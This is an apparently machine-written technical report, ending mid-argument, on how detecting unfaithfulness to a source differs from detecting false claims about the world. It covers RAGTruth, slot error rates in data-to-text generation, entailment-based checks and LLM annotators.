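# Detecting unfaithfulness to a source and detecting false claims about the world

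## Two standards for a generated statement: the source and the world

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. People use these models to summarize documents, turn database records into readable prose and answer questions, and some of the output is wrong. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations, though the word has no agreed meaning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Some authors use it for any departure from a given text, and others use it for any factual mistake.

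A model can misreport a document that a user supplied, and it can make a false claim about the world. These are different failures, and anyone who wants to catch them automatically has to decide whether one detector can handle both or each needs its own. That depends a good deal on how much the two failures overlap, and judging the overlap requires keeping their definitions separate.

The *source* is the text or data that a model receives and is expected to report, such as a database record, a news article or a set of search results. A statement is *unfaithful* if the source contradicts it or does not support it, whether or not the statement is true. A statement is *false* if it describes the world incorrectly, whatever the source contains. In a *context-grounded* setting, the model must answer from a supplied source, so both standards apply. In a *closed-book* setting, the model has no source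 and answers from what it learned in training, so its statements can be judged only as true or false.

### Four kinds of statement

An invented restaurant, The Mill, has a year-old record with three entries: food = Italian, area = riverside, reservations = no. The Mill has since started taking reservations. It has a terrace and does not deliver, but the record mentions neither fact. A model that writes a description from this record can produce any of the following.

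| | True in the world | False in the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The record supports it** | "The Mill serves Italian food." | "The Mill does not take reservations." |
| **The record does not support it** | "The Mill has a terrace." | "The Mill delivers." |

A perfect check against the record flags the statements in the bottom row, and a perfect check against the world flags those in the right-hand column. The two checks give the same result for the statements about the Italian food and the delivery, but different results for those about the reservations and the terrace.

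Sometimes no answer can satisfy both standards. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the document puts the Games, "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the document, while "Mars" is faithful but false. The same conflict arises whenever a search step returns an inaccurate passage. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) deliberately corrupts the retrieved text so that models give false answers that match it.

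The two standards can also give very different results for ordinary output. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) scored the same responses against both the passages the model had received and a whole library of climate documents, which stood in for the world. For ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate science, the passages supported 30% of the claims and the library supported 61%, so roughly three claims in ten had support in the library but not in the passages. For a small version of Llama 3.1, a general model from Meta, the figures were much closer, at 67% and 72%. An automatic judge did the scoring, and the library scores are probably too low because the search step missed some relevant evidence.

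### Supported, contradicted, undetermined

In the table, "does not support" covers both statements that conflict with the record and statements that the record neither confirms nor rules out. "The Mill takes reservations" is an example of the first kind, and "The Mill has a terrace" is an example of the second. Both are unfaithful to the record, although both happen to be true.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, states the distinction between faithfulness and factuality in general form. Let *x* be the input to a model and *E* the evidence available for judging the output. *E* may be a source supplied with the input, *C(x)*; material retrieved by a search step, *R(x)*; or a reference for the state of the world at a date, *W<sub>t</sub>*. *E* supports each claim, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. Faithfulness is support from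 *C(x)* or *R(x)*, and factuality is consistency with *W<sub>t</sub>*.

The subscript *t* is needed because a statement's truth can change over time. "The Mill does not take reservations" was true when someone compiled the record and is false now, though neither the sentence nor the record has changed. The two standards also treat undetermined claims differently, since a claim that the source leaves open is unfaithful, but a claim that nobody can check against the world is not necessarily false.

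Not everyone would count the terrace as an error. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation should name a reference world (whatever counts as the truth for the task) and a conflict policy (the rule for which authority takes precedence when two disagree). Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown, and an output contains a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. If the record is the reference world, the claim about the terrace is unknown, so it is not a hallucination under their definition.

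Their opening example shows why they want the policy spelled out. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might call that a hallucination, and one who works on open questions might not. Naming a conflict policy settles which standard applies to a given task, but the two standards remain distinct, and a detector still has to apply the selected one well.

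### Why "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" mislead

Much of the literature also classifies errors as *intrinsic* or *extrinsic*. In their original usage, these terms do not match the two standards, although the names suggest that intrinsic errors contradict the source and extrinsic errors contradict the world.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of hallucination relative to the source document. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the document, and extrinsic hallucinations add material that isn't in it. In one example, the source article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. Calling Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" in a summary was an intrinsic hallucination, because it wrongly combined terms from the article. Dating the election to 2016 was extrinsic, because the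 article gives no year. The date was correct, and the paper calls correct additions of this kind *factual hallucinations*.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) still judges output against the source but defines the two categories differently. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted by it. This definition reclassifies the earlier error about Khan as extrinsic, because the complaint was that the article did not confirm the claim. The survey also notes that research on question answering mostly studied "intrinsic" hallucination with world knowledge as the source, so the word was already being used inconsistently.

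Once models routinely answered questions without a document, "extrinsic" came to be defined by more than the output's relation to a source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) applies it to output that cannot be verified from the source or from external knowledge bases. *HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, applies it to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) adopts this definition. False output can still be consistent with the training data. Under the *HalluLens* definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but is not hallucinating. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes extrinsic errors as contradicting "the training data or external reality". It illustrates intrinsic errors with models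 that miscount the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", although no document is involved.

The meaning of "intrinsic" has broadened as well. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) uses it for anything that does not follow from the input, so "it is cold and windy" is an intrinsic hallucination when the input is "it is cold and wet". The terrace at The Mill is extrinsic by the definitions of Maynez and Ji but intrinsic by Gogoulou's. It is also intrinsic on a literal reading of the *HalluLens* definition, which includes content that the input fails to support. A result about "extrinsic hallucinations" could therefore concern true additions to a document or false answers from memory. Below, this report uses the two words only when describing studies that use them.

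### The detectors, and how researchers score them

A *monitor* is any detector that runs on a system's outputs to flag errors. Four kinds come up repeatedly.

A *support verifier* judges whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Many verifiers are natural language inference models, which learn from pairs of sentences to predict entailment, contradiction or neither. These labels closely match the three values above. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) describes using such a model either to compare a whole response with the source or to check the response one claim at a time, after breaking it into single-sentence claims. The verdict's reliability depends on the evidence, so a verifier given The Mill's old record will accept the sentence about reservations.

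A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to look for errors. If the instructions include the source, it acts as a support verifier. Otherwise, it has to rely on what it learned in training to judge whether the statement is true.

An *uncertainty estimator* measures how unsure the generating model is. It may use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, its internal states, or the spread of its answers to a repeated question. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. An estimator would give these answers a high uncertainty score because they disagree, without consulting any evidence. But it can miss an error that the model repeats every time.

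A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and outputs a score. It is trained on labelled examples, and may learn something different from examples of unfaithful statements than from examples of false ones. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models rarely give. Belikova and Rykov note that some probes can run on a separate open model that processes the same text, though the score is then based on that model's activations instead of the original model's.

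The usual measure of a monitor is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the monitor gives a random bad output a higher score than a random good one, with ties counting half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a support verifier gives the four sentences about The Mill these scores, where higher means more suspicious: delivery 0.9, terrace 0.8, Italian food 0.2, reservations 0.1. If "bad" means unfaithful, the bad sentences are delivery and terrace. Both score higher than the other two sentences, so the verifier ranks all four pairs of bad and good sentences correctly and its AUROC is 1. If "bad" means false, the bad sentences are delivery and reservations. Delivery scores higher than both true sentences and reservations scores lower than both, so the verifier ranks two of the four pairs correctly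 and its AUROC is 0.5.

The same scores on the same sentences are perfect by one standard and no better than chance by the other. The example exaggerates the difference because it puts exactly one sentence in each cell. If nearly all unsupported statements were also false, and nearly all supported ones true, the two figures would almost coincide. Whether a support verifier can also detect false statements therefore depends partly on how statements are distributed across the cells, which is an empirical question.

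### RAG and the RAGTruth dataset

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) is the most common setting in which both standards apply. A search step fetches passages that seem relevant to a question, the system adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. This gives the model information that is newer or more specialised than its training data, but it does not guarantee that the answer is faithful to the passages.

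Several of the studies discussed below test their detectors on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,790 such answers that six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) gave to 2,965 inputs. The inputs cover three tasks. In question answering, the models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages. In summarization, they condensed news articles. In data-to-text writing, they described a restaurant or bar from its structured record on the review site Yelp and up to three customer reviews.

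Two annotators read each response and marked the exact words that the source did not support. They agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of the time on individual spans, and a third review covered cases where they differed considerably. Each span is labeled as either a *conflict*, which contradicts the source, or *baseless information*, which adds to it, and each kind can be evident or subtle, making four labels in all. For instance, one record listed reservations as false, and a model wrote that the restaurant "takes reservations", which is an evident conflict. Another record listed only takeout, and a model wrote "takeout and delivery options", which is evident baseless information. About 43% of all responses contain at least one marked span. The share is 69% in data-to-text writing and roughly 30% in each of the other tasks.

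The labels record whether a span is faithful to the source, not whether it is true. Niu and colleagues counted unmentioned content as hallucination even where it might well be correct, because RAG applications usually forbid it. They gave such spans an extra tag, which 1,928 of the 14,289 labelled spans carry. Where a Yelp field was empty, models often wrote it up as a "no", and the annotators marked this as baseless because an empty field doesn't settle the answer either way. These cases account for 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked spans in data-to-text writing, so a detector's score on this task partly reflects how it treats empty fields.

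*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) classifies RAGTruth as a benchmark of intrinsic hallucination. But RAGTruth contains far more baseless additions than conflicts, and Ji and colleagues called such additions extrinsic.

Researchers were still using the dataset in the autumn of 2026, for example in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The standard split has 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing. All six original models date from 2023, and newer ones may well make different mistakes. *LUMINA* (2025) uses an extended test set that adds responses from one newer model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

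## Additions, omissions and wrong values in data-to-text generation

The restaurant descriptions in RAGTruth are examples of *data-to-text generation*, a line of research older than today's language models. Some of the strictest work on the task came from people who built spoken dialogue systems, such as a telephone service that helps callers find a hotel or restaurant. One component selects the facts to give the caller and passes them as a short record to a generator, which puts them into words. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018), in *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*, point out that this generator does no content selection, which means choosing which facts to mention. A correct text therefore states all the facts in the record and no others.

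Under that rule, errors are easy to define and count. Each entry in the record is a *slot*, an attribute with a value, such as area = riverside. A text can leave a slot out (an *omission*), give it the wrong value, or include a slot that the record does not have (an *addition*). In the E2E Challenge, a 2017 competition in generating restaurant descriptions, three systems each made a different one of these errors on a record with the slots name = Cotto, type = coffee shop and near = The Bakers.

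| Text | Error |
| --- | --- |
| "Cotto is a place near The Bakers." | Omission: the type is missing |
| "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers." | Wrong value: it is a coffee shop |
| "Cotto is a coffee shop with a low price range", near The Bakers | Addition: the record gives no price |

Unlike the errors about The Mill, the omission leaves a text that the record fully supports, since Cotto is a place near The Bakers. A checker can find that the text leaves out the fact that Cotto is a coffee shop only by comparing it with the record, and a closed-book answer has no record to compare it with.

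### The slot error rate

The *slot error rate* (SER) combines the three errors into one number. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, define it as follows:

SER = (additions + omissions + wrong values) / number of slots in the record

Each of the texts above has one error for three slots, so they all score 33%. The rate doesn't distinguish between types of error, so papers usually also report the number of additions, omissions and wrong values. Additions raise the numerator but not the denominator, so a text with enough of them can score above 100%.

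The data that the challenge organisers collected includes a longer record, about Cotto, with seven slots: name = Cotto, type = coffee shop, food = English, price range = less than £20, customer rating = low, area = riverside, near = The Portland Arms. Four people each wrote a description of it.

| Description | Errors | SER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First: states all seven slots | None | 0/7 = 0% |
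| Second: gives the price range as £20 | One wrong value | 1/7 = 14% |
| Third: puts Cotto in the city centre and gives no price | One wrong value, one omission | 2/7 = 29% |
| Fourth: mentions neither the food nor the area | Two omissions | 2/7 = 29% |

In total, there were five errors in 28 slots, or 18%. Humans wrote these texts, and the computer systems in the competition learned from similar ones.

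The measure was originally narrower. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, built a generator for restaurants and hotels in San Francisco and defined its slot error rate as (*p* + *q*) / *N*, where *N* is the number of slots in the input, *p* the number missing from the text and *q* the number of redundant ones. The formula has no term for wrong values. It hardly needed one, because the generator wrote placeholders for values such as the restaurant's name or address, and a later step copied the values in from the input. They counted errors by counting placeholders, so the measure could not handle slots with no value to copy, such as a yes-or-no slot for whether a restaurant allows children, or a slot for which the caller has no preference.

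Wen and colleagues used the slot error rate to improve the output as well as to score it. Their system generated 20 candidate sentences for each input, and a reranking step penalized candidates with missing or redundant slots. The generator, SC-LSTM, had a learned gate that tracked which slots still had to be expressed. It reached a slot error rate of 0.62% on restaurants and 0.78% on hotels, though the inputs were short, with about two slots each.

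The E2E data made counting harder because, although a program can still swap a restaurant's name for a placeholder, a description may express "less than £20" as "cheap" and "low" as "one-star". In the full report on the competition, *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) therefore used a *slot-matching script*, a program with a list of text patterns for every value of every attribute. They also added a term for wrong values, which were now possible, and another for repetitions. The cleaning study by Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser dropped the repetitions, which gives the formula above. Slot error rates from different papers therefore don't measure quite the same thing. They are also estimates, since no list of patterns covers every correct way to phrase a fact.

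The organisers ran the script on the 20 main entries and their own baseline, a neural network named TGen. Omissions were the most common problem. For TGen, 79% of the outputs matched the record, 16% only left something out, 3% only added something and 2% did both. The script found something missing from 94% of the texts produced by an entry from Sheffield, which had no mechanism for checking its output against the record. This system still came first of the 21 for naturalness, which crowdworkers judged without seeing the records, but other crowdworkers who saw the records put it in the bottom group for overall quality. Its sentences were short and fluent, but they left out facts. For example, "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One" omits that Clowns is a coffee shop with a customer rating of three out of five.

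The results for additions were less clear. The organisers also asked crowdworkers to mark missing and added information, and for every system they reported more texts with additions alone than the script did. The gap was widest for TUDA, a system with handwritten templates, where the script rated every output perfect but the crowdworkers found additions in 19% of them. Some of this is probably noise, because the organisers did not check the crowdworkers' accuracy, and a later paper calls these ratings unreliable and says they overestimated the number of errors. But the script also has a weakness in handling additions, which the section on entailment below explains.

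### Omissions and noisy training data

The training data may be one reason the systems left so much out. The E2E dataset has 51,426 pairs, each matching a record with a description written by crowdworkers, and the records draw on eight attributes, or slots. The organisers asked the crowdworkers to include everything in the record but did not penalise them for skipping a slot. When Dušek and colleagues checked 50 random pairs by hand, 30 matched, 11 had missing content and 9 had additional content, so about 40% were faulty. The slot-level error rate, as estimated by the script, was 17.69% in the training set and 11.49% in the test set.

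In the cleaning study, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser tried to repair this by changing the records, because rewriting tens of thousands of descriptions would have been expensive. Their script identified the slots each description expressed and attached a new record listing exactly those. The third description of Cotto got a record with area = city centre and no price range. If Cotto is really by the river, the new record is false, but that doesn't matter here because a generator needs examples in which the text matches its record, whether or not either is right about the restaurant.

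The researchers checked 200 cleaned pairs by hand and found that the script had made at least one mistake in 39 of them, for a slot error rate of 4.2%. The script had measured a rate of zero on the cleaned data. The researchers also removed any training examples whose records appeared in the test set.

They then trained three versions of TGen on the original and on the cleaned data. The plain version outputs its most probable text. The standard version generates several candidates and uses a learned classifier to pick the one with the fewest apparent slot errors. The third version uses the slot-matching script to pick instead. Because the same script also measures the slot errors, this version's scores look better than they should. They also trained Wen's SC-LSTM. The table gives slot error rates in percent on the original test set, averaged over five training runs.

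| Training data | TGen, no reranker | TGen, learned reranker | TGen, script as reranker | SC-LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 15.94 | 4.27 | 1.80 | 31.51 |
| Only additions cleaned | 13.09 | 3.09 | 1.45 | not tested |
| Only omissions cleaned | 2.61 | 0.53 | 0.24 | not tested |
| Fully cleaned | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 29.37 |

Cleaning the data cut TGen's errors by 94% without a reranker and by 97% with the learned one. Cleaning alone also led to a lower error rate (0.97%) than the learned reranker alone (4.27%). Fluency fell slightly.

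Almost all of the errors were omissions. Plain TGen, trained on the original data, scored 15.94 points of slot error, of which 15.77 were missing slots, 0.11 were wrong values and 0.06 were additions. Dušek and colleagues confirmed this pattern by reading 100 outputs of the standard version, where they found 22 omissions, no additions and no wrong values. When trained on fully cleaned data, that version made no slot errors on the same 100 records. They read 400 outputs in total, 100 for each kind of training data, and the script had misjudged only two. The script is much more reliable on machine-written text than on human descriptions, because the systems stick to common phrasings.

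Most of the improvement in the table came from cleaning the omissions in the training data, which reduced both omissions and additions in TGen's output. The researchers had suspected that TGen omitted slots more often than it added them because of noise in the training data, but they reported that this result did not support that explanation. Cleaning also raised the number of distinct records in the training set from 4,862 to 8,362, so TGen saw more varied and more complex examples as well as more accurate ones. The gains held up on a cleaned and harder test set, where the error of plain TGen fell from 10.31% to 1.72%. The researchers took this as a sign that accuracy mattered more than variety, but they left separating the two effects to later work.

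SC-LSTM is the exception, as cleaning the data lowered its error rate only from 31.51% to 29.37%. Wen and colleagues had reported rates below 1% for it on their own data. SC-LSTM also made many more additions and wrong values than TGen. Dušek and colleagues suggest that it depends on replacing most values with placeholders, whereas the E2E setup replaced only some.

It was also unusual for omissions to dominate. Dušek and colleagues noted that research on image captions, sports reports, machine translation and question answering mostly reported additions. A common explanation was that models rely too much on which words usually go together. The researchers thought a similar reliance could produce omissions in the E2E data, where test records are longer than training records (6.91 slots on average, against 5.52).

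A simpler reason may be that many test records contain all eight attributes, so a description can omit any of them but has no further attribute to add. The script's patterns don't cover other additions, such as a terrace. The E2E results are therefore good evidence that neural generators omit facts, but rather weak evidence that they seldom invent them.

### Checking entailment in both directions

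A slot-matching script has to be written by hand and works for only one small domain. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner (2020) replaced it with a general support verifier, an off-the-shelf natural language inference model that they used without further training. The model assigns a probability to each of its three labels. They reasoned that a text states all and only the facts in its record if the text and the facts entail each other.

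Their example is a record for a restaurant named Blue Spice, with two slots, type = pub and area = riverside. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The check first uses a simple template to turn each slot into a sentence, "Blue Spice is a pub" and "Blue Spice is located in the riverside," and then runs in two directions.

To find omissions, the method takes the generated text as the premise and tests each fact separately as a hypothesis. Any fact the text does not entail is an omission. To find additions, the method joins all the facts into one premise and tests the whole text as the hypothesis. If the facts do not entail the text, the text contains something extra. A test passes only if entailment gets the highest of the three probabilities.

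| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neither | Entailment | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is in the riverside | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Stated |
| Both facts | Generated text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Addition |

The verdicts are right, since the text never mentions a pub and the record has nothing about children. The probabilities are odder, because the model rates the pub fact as a contradiction although the text just doesn't mention it. This doesn't change the verdict, because the method counts both contradiction and lack of support as failure. For the same reason, the method has no separate verdict for a wrong value. If the text had placed Blue Spice in the city centre, the text wouldn't have entailed the riverside fact and the facts wouldn't have entailed the text, so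 the check would have reported an omission and an addition.

The search for omissions identifies the missing fact, but the search for additions returns one verdict on the whole text and does not locate the extra content.

On outputs from the E2E Challenge, the check agreed with the handcrafted script 93.3% of the time on whether a text had an error and 91.1% of the time on the exact verdict (correct, omission, addition or both). Dušek and Kasner read 100 of the disagreements and judged that the check was right in 45. The script missed some additions, such as "with full service", because they match none of the eight attributes. The check did not accept some indirect wording, such as "cheap" for a price below £20 or "adult-only" for a place that is not family-friendly.

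They also compared several tools with expert labels, using TGen outputs and human descriptions from the cleaning study. One tool was the slot aligner from Slug2Slug, the system that won the E2E Challenge. The aligner looks for each input fact in the text by keyword. It checks only that the facts are present, so it cannot detect additions.

| Tool | Accuracy on TGen outputs | Accuracy on human descriptions | Share of faulty human descriptions found |
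| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slug2Slug aligner | 100% | 76.5% | 55% |
| Slot-matching script | 99.5% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Two-way entailment | 97.8% | 70.0% | 62.5% |

The aligner, which cannot detect additions, got a perfect score on the system outputs because the hand check of TGen's texts had found only omissions. On the human descriptions, which do contain additions, it missed 45% of the faulty texts. A test on TGen's outputs alone would have made it look like the best of the three detectors.

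The other high scores also need careful reading, because few of the outputs were faulty. The hand check had counted 46 omissions in 400 outputs, so at most 46 outputs were faulty, and a tool that approved everything would have been right at least 88.5% of the time. About one in six of the entailment check's alarms on these outputs was false. Its weak result on human descriptions is partly due to the slot type = restaurant, which writers add or drop freely. When Dušek and Kasner ignored that value, the check found 97.6% of the faulty descriptions, with an accuracy of 76.5%.

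The check transfers to other datasets better than a script does. On WebNLG, a dataset of short texts about people, places and other entities from an online knowledge base, it matched crowdworkers' judgements more than 75% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers sided with the check in 42.

### When the system chooses what to report

Everything so far assumes that a good text mentions every fact in its input. That is reasonable for a record with seven slots but not for the statistics of a basketball game, which list many numbers for each player, of which a reporter uses only a few. If a game had 400 entries and an accurate report used 40, the report's slot error rate would be 90%, entirely because of acceptable omissions.

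When a system is meant to report only part of its data, a check can still require that the text contain only facts from the data, but it can't require all of them. Dušek and Kasner suggest two options. If the system selects its facts in a separate step, the check can compare the text with the selected facts to find both additions and omissions. Otherwise, it can only look for additions. The second option can't detect whether the report left out something important, such as the final score, because the data alone doesn't determine which omissions matter.

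Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter's *Generation Challenges: Results of the Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task* describes a 2021 competition they organised to find factual errors in machine-written summaries of basketball games. Human annotators supplied the correct answers by marking wrong numbers, names and words, misleading context, and statements they could not check. They compared each summary with published basketball statistics rather than the data given to the system that wrote it, so a true statement that was absent from the input did not count as an error.

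This makes the competition a test of detecting false claims, even though its texts come from a data-to-text task. A detector that flagged every addition would lose marks for each one that was true. The E2E labels count additions as errors even when they are true, so a detector's score on either is weak evidence of how it would do on the other.

### Language models as writers and as annotators

Language models can now write such texts without task-specific training, and researchers also use the models to look for the errors. Two recent studies describe these errors and examine how closely people and models agree on them.

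Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, had four language models write summaries of weather forecasts, phone specifications and football matches from data freshly downloaded so that no model could have seen it in training. Annotators marked errors word by word, using six labels that included *contradictory* for a conflict with the data, *misleading* for a fact that is technically true but distorts the picture, and *not checkable* for a fact that the data cannot confirm. The researchers drew on Thomson and Reiter's earlier guidelines for basketball reports, but changed the standard so that *not checkable* applied regardless of what an annotator might have found by looking the fact up.

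The human annotators came from the 50 candidates, out of 230, who passed a qualifying test, but they still often disagreed with each other. The best language models (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, all from early 2025) mostly agreed with the annotators as well as the annotators agreed among themselves. This is weak evidence that the models were accurate, because human agreement was low. When the researchers reviewed 108 of the human annotations, they judged 49 (45%) correct and 31 incorrect. Another 17 marked a real problem under the wrong label, and the rest were partly correct or undecidable. The models did about as well, with 49.5% of their annotations correct, although that figure also includes a task on propaganda in news articles.

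The models and the human annotators often marked different errors. In the model annotations that the researchers judged correct, only 24% of characters overlapped with human annotations under the same label, and 51% under any label. So a detector that disagrees with a human label on this kind of text may well be right. The models' typical mistakes were flagging a rounded number as misleading and marking wind speeds as missing from data that included them. The clearest difference was in cost, which was about $500 per 1,000 texts with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini.

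Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) counted errors in texts generated from five kinds of data in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*. They cite earlier work in which 76% to 86% of the texts from open models with 7 billion parameters had at least one error. In their own experiments, they gave GPT-5.1 each text with its input data and had it mark the errors. The table shows the average number of errors per text for four of their systems. The last system is a small model that they trained on texts a larger model had written from the same kinds of data as the test data.

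| System | Entity descriptions | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health charts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, after training | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Error rates depend heavily on the input. The entity records are only about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and even a small model makes less than one error per text on them. A weather record is more than 3,000 tokens long, and the model has to summarise the numbers as well as repeat them.

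The training also changed the mix of errors. Averaged over the five kinds of data, the small model's uncheckable statements fell from 0.53 per text to 0.05, so it rarely added anything that wasn't in the data. But it still got values wrong, making 1.13 statements per text that contradicted the data, compared with 0.14 to 0.50 for the larger systems. By contrast, TGen's errors were nearly all omissions, and those of the models in RAGTruth were mostly additions.

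These counts don't include omissions. Song and colleagues have no error type for them, and Kasner and colleagues acknowledge that marking words in a text is a poor way to record what the text leaves out. RAGTruth's labels don't record missing information either. The apparent shift from omissions in 2019 to additions and wrong values today is therefore partly a change in what researchers count.

A model could lower its error count by writing less, so Song and colleagues separately measured how much of the relevant content each text covered. The trained small model covered more than untrained and differently trained models of its size, so its lower error rate did not come from writing less.

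Three people also labelled 240 of the texts by hand. They and GPT-5.1 agreed closely on which systems were better overall, with a correlation above 0.90. Agreement among the three people on individual labels was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.81 for incorrect facts, but much lower, and in places negative, for misleading and uncheckable statements. People can thus agree fairly well that a text contradicts its data, but much less well that it has gone beyond the data, so a detector of additions has to learn from less consistent labels.

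## The case for separate detectors

The two tasks differ in the evidence a detector can use, the kinds of error it has to find, and what happens inside the model when the model makes those errors. Each difference supports an argument for separate detectors, but there is a good reply to all three arguments.

### The evidence

The first argument is that a detector's design depends on its inputs, which differ between the two settings. When a model describes The Mill from its record, the detector can read the same record and needs nothing else to judge whether a sentence is faithful to it. When a model answers from memory, the input contains only the question. The detector then has to search for evidence, rely on its own training, or measure how unsure the generating model is.

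Existing tools often divide along these lines. *FaithLens* (2025) trains a detector to judge whether claims are faithful to a given document, and does not cover false statements that a model makes from memory. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts two lines of research, fact verification and hallucination detection. Fact verification compares a statement by a person or a model with outside evidence. Hallucination detection, as the paper uses the term, relies on the generating model's internal states, so it can work without outside evidence but cannot check a statement that a person wrote.

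Bang and colleagues make a fuller case for treating the two problems separately, though they define the boundary differently. They use the word *oracle* for the source used to judge whether an output is right. For factuality, the oracle lies outside the model, and people may disagree about what it should be. For hallucination, the oracle is whatever the model had access to, either in its input or in its training data. In one of their examples, a model is asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. If it describes the shop's collection of novels, it is hallucinating, because nothing in its training data supports the description. A model that names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host is out of date rather than hallucinating.

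HalluLens adds that the two problems need different remedies. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it is unsure, but this doesn't give it any more knowledge. Supplying newer information can improve factuality. On PreciseWikiQA, the paper's test of 5,000 short questions written from Wikipedia pages, Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% of the questions and got 27% of the rest wrong, while GPT-4o declined 4% and got 45% of the rest wrong. Llama had the lower hallucination rate, but GPT-4o answered 53% of all the questions correctly, against 32% for Llama.

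In practice, however, it is hard to separate consistency with the training data from correctness. People outside the company that trained a model usually cannot search its training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in and assume that the models trained on it. PreciseWikiQA counts an answer as a hallucination if it disagrees with the answer taken from the Wikipedia page, or if the judge cannot verify it. That is very close to an ordinary test of correctness. For longer answers, Bang and colleagues leave out internet search because it would check claims against the latest facts instead of the training data. The two standards then give different results mainly where Wikipedia is wrong, incomplete or out of date.

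Their argument is also more about benchmarks and remedies than detectors. They show that a single hallucination score can obscure two different problems, which is a good reason to measure them separately. But that doesn't mean a detector that finds one kind of error must miss the other.

The most direct reply to the argument from evidence is that a system can often retrieve the missing evidence, which gives the detector a text to compare with the claim. Even without retrieval, a detector's input can include an optional field for the source. The question-answering template in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detection, has such a field for a passage or retrieved evidence. The difference in inputs is therefore not by itself an obstacle to using one detector for both tasks, though a shared template doesn't make the detector good at both.

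### Slot errors without a record

The second argument is that errors do not carry over from one setting to the other. It assumes that a detector must be built around particular kinds of error, and that some errors in a context-grounded setting have no equivalent in a closed-book one. The three slot errors provide a test of the second assumption.

A wrong value in an answer based on a source does have an equivalent among false claims about the world. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) discusses a RAGTruth record for The Lark, a restaurant in Santa Barbara. The record lists the restaurant as closed on Mondays, open until 22:00 on Fridays and Saturdays, and open until 21:00 on the other days. Llama 2 7B wrote that it was open from 17:00 to 22:00 every day, and Mistral 7B wrote that it was open until midnight every day. The same models could have made the same mistake if asked about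 The Lark's hours without the record. The detector would then have to compare the answer with the restaurant's real hours, but the error would still be a wrong value for a known attribute.

Additions to a source have no equivalent in closed-book answering, because everything in a closed-book answer goes beyond the input. If someone asks where the 2024 Olympics took place, "Paris" is not in the question, so a detector that flagged additions to the input would flag the correct answer along with every incorrect one. The slot error rate couldn't be calculated either, because it divides by the number of slots in the input record, which would be zero.

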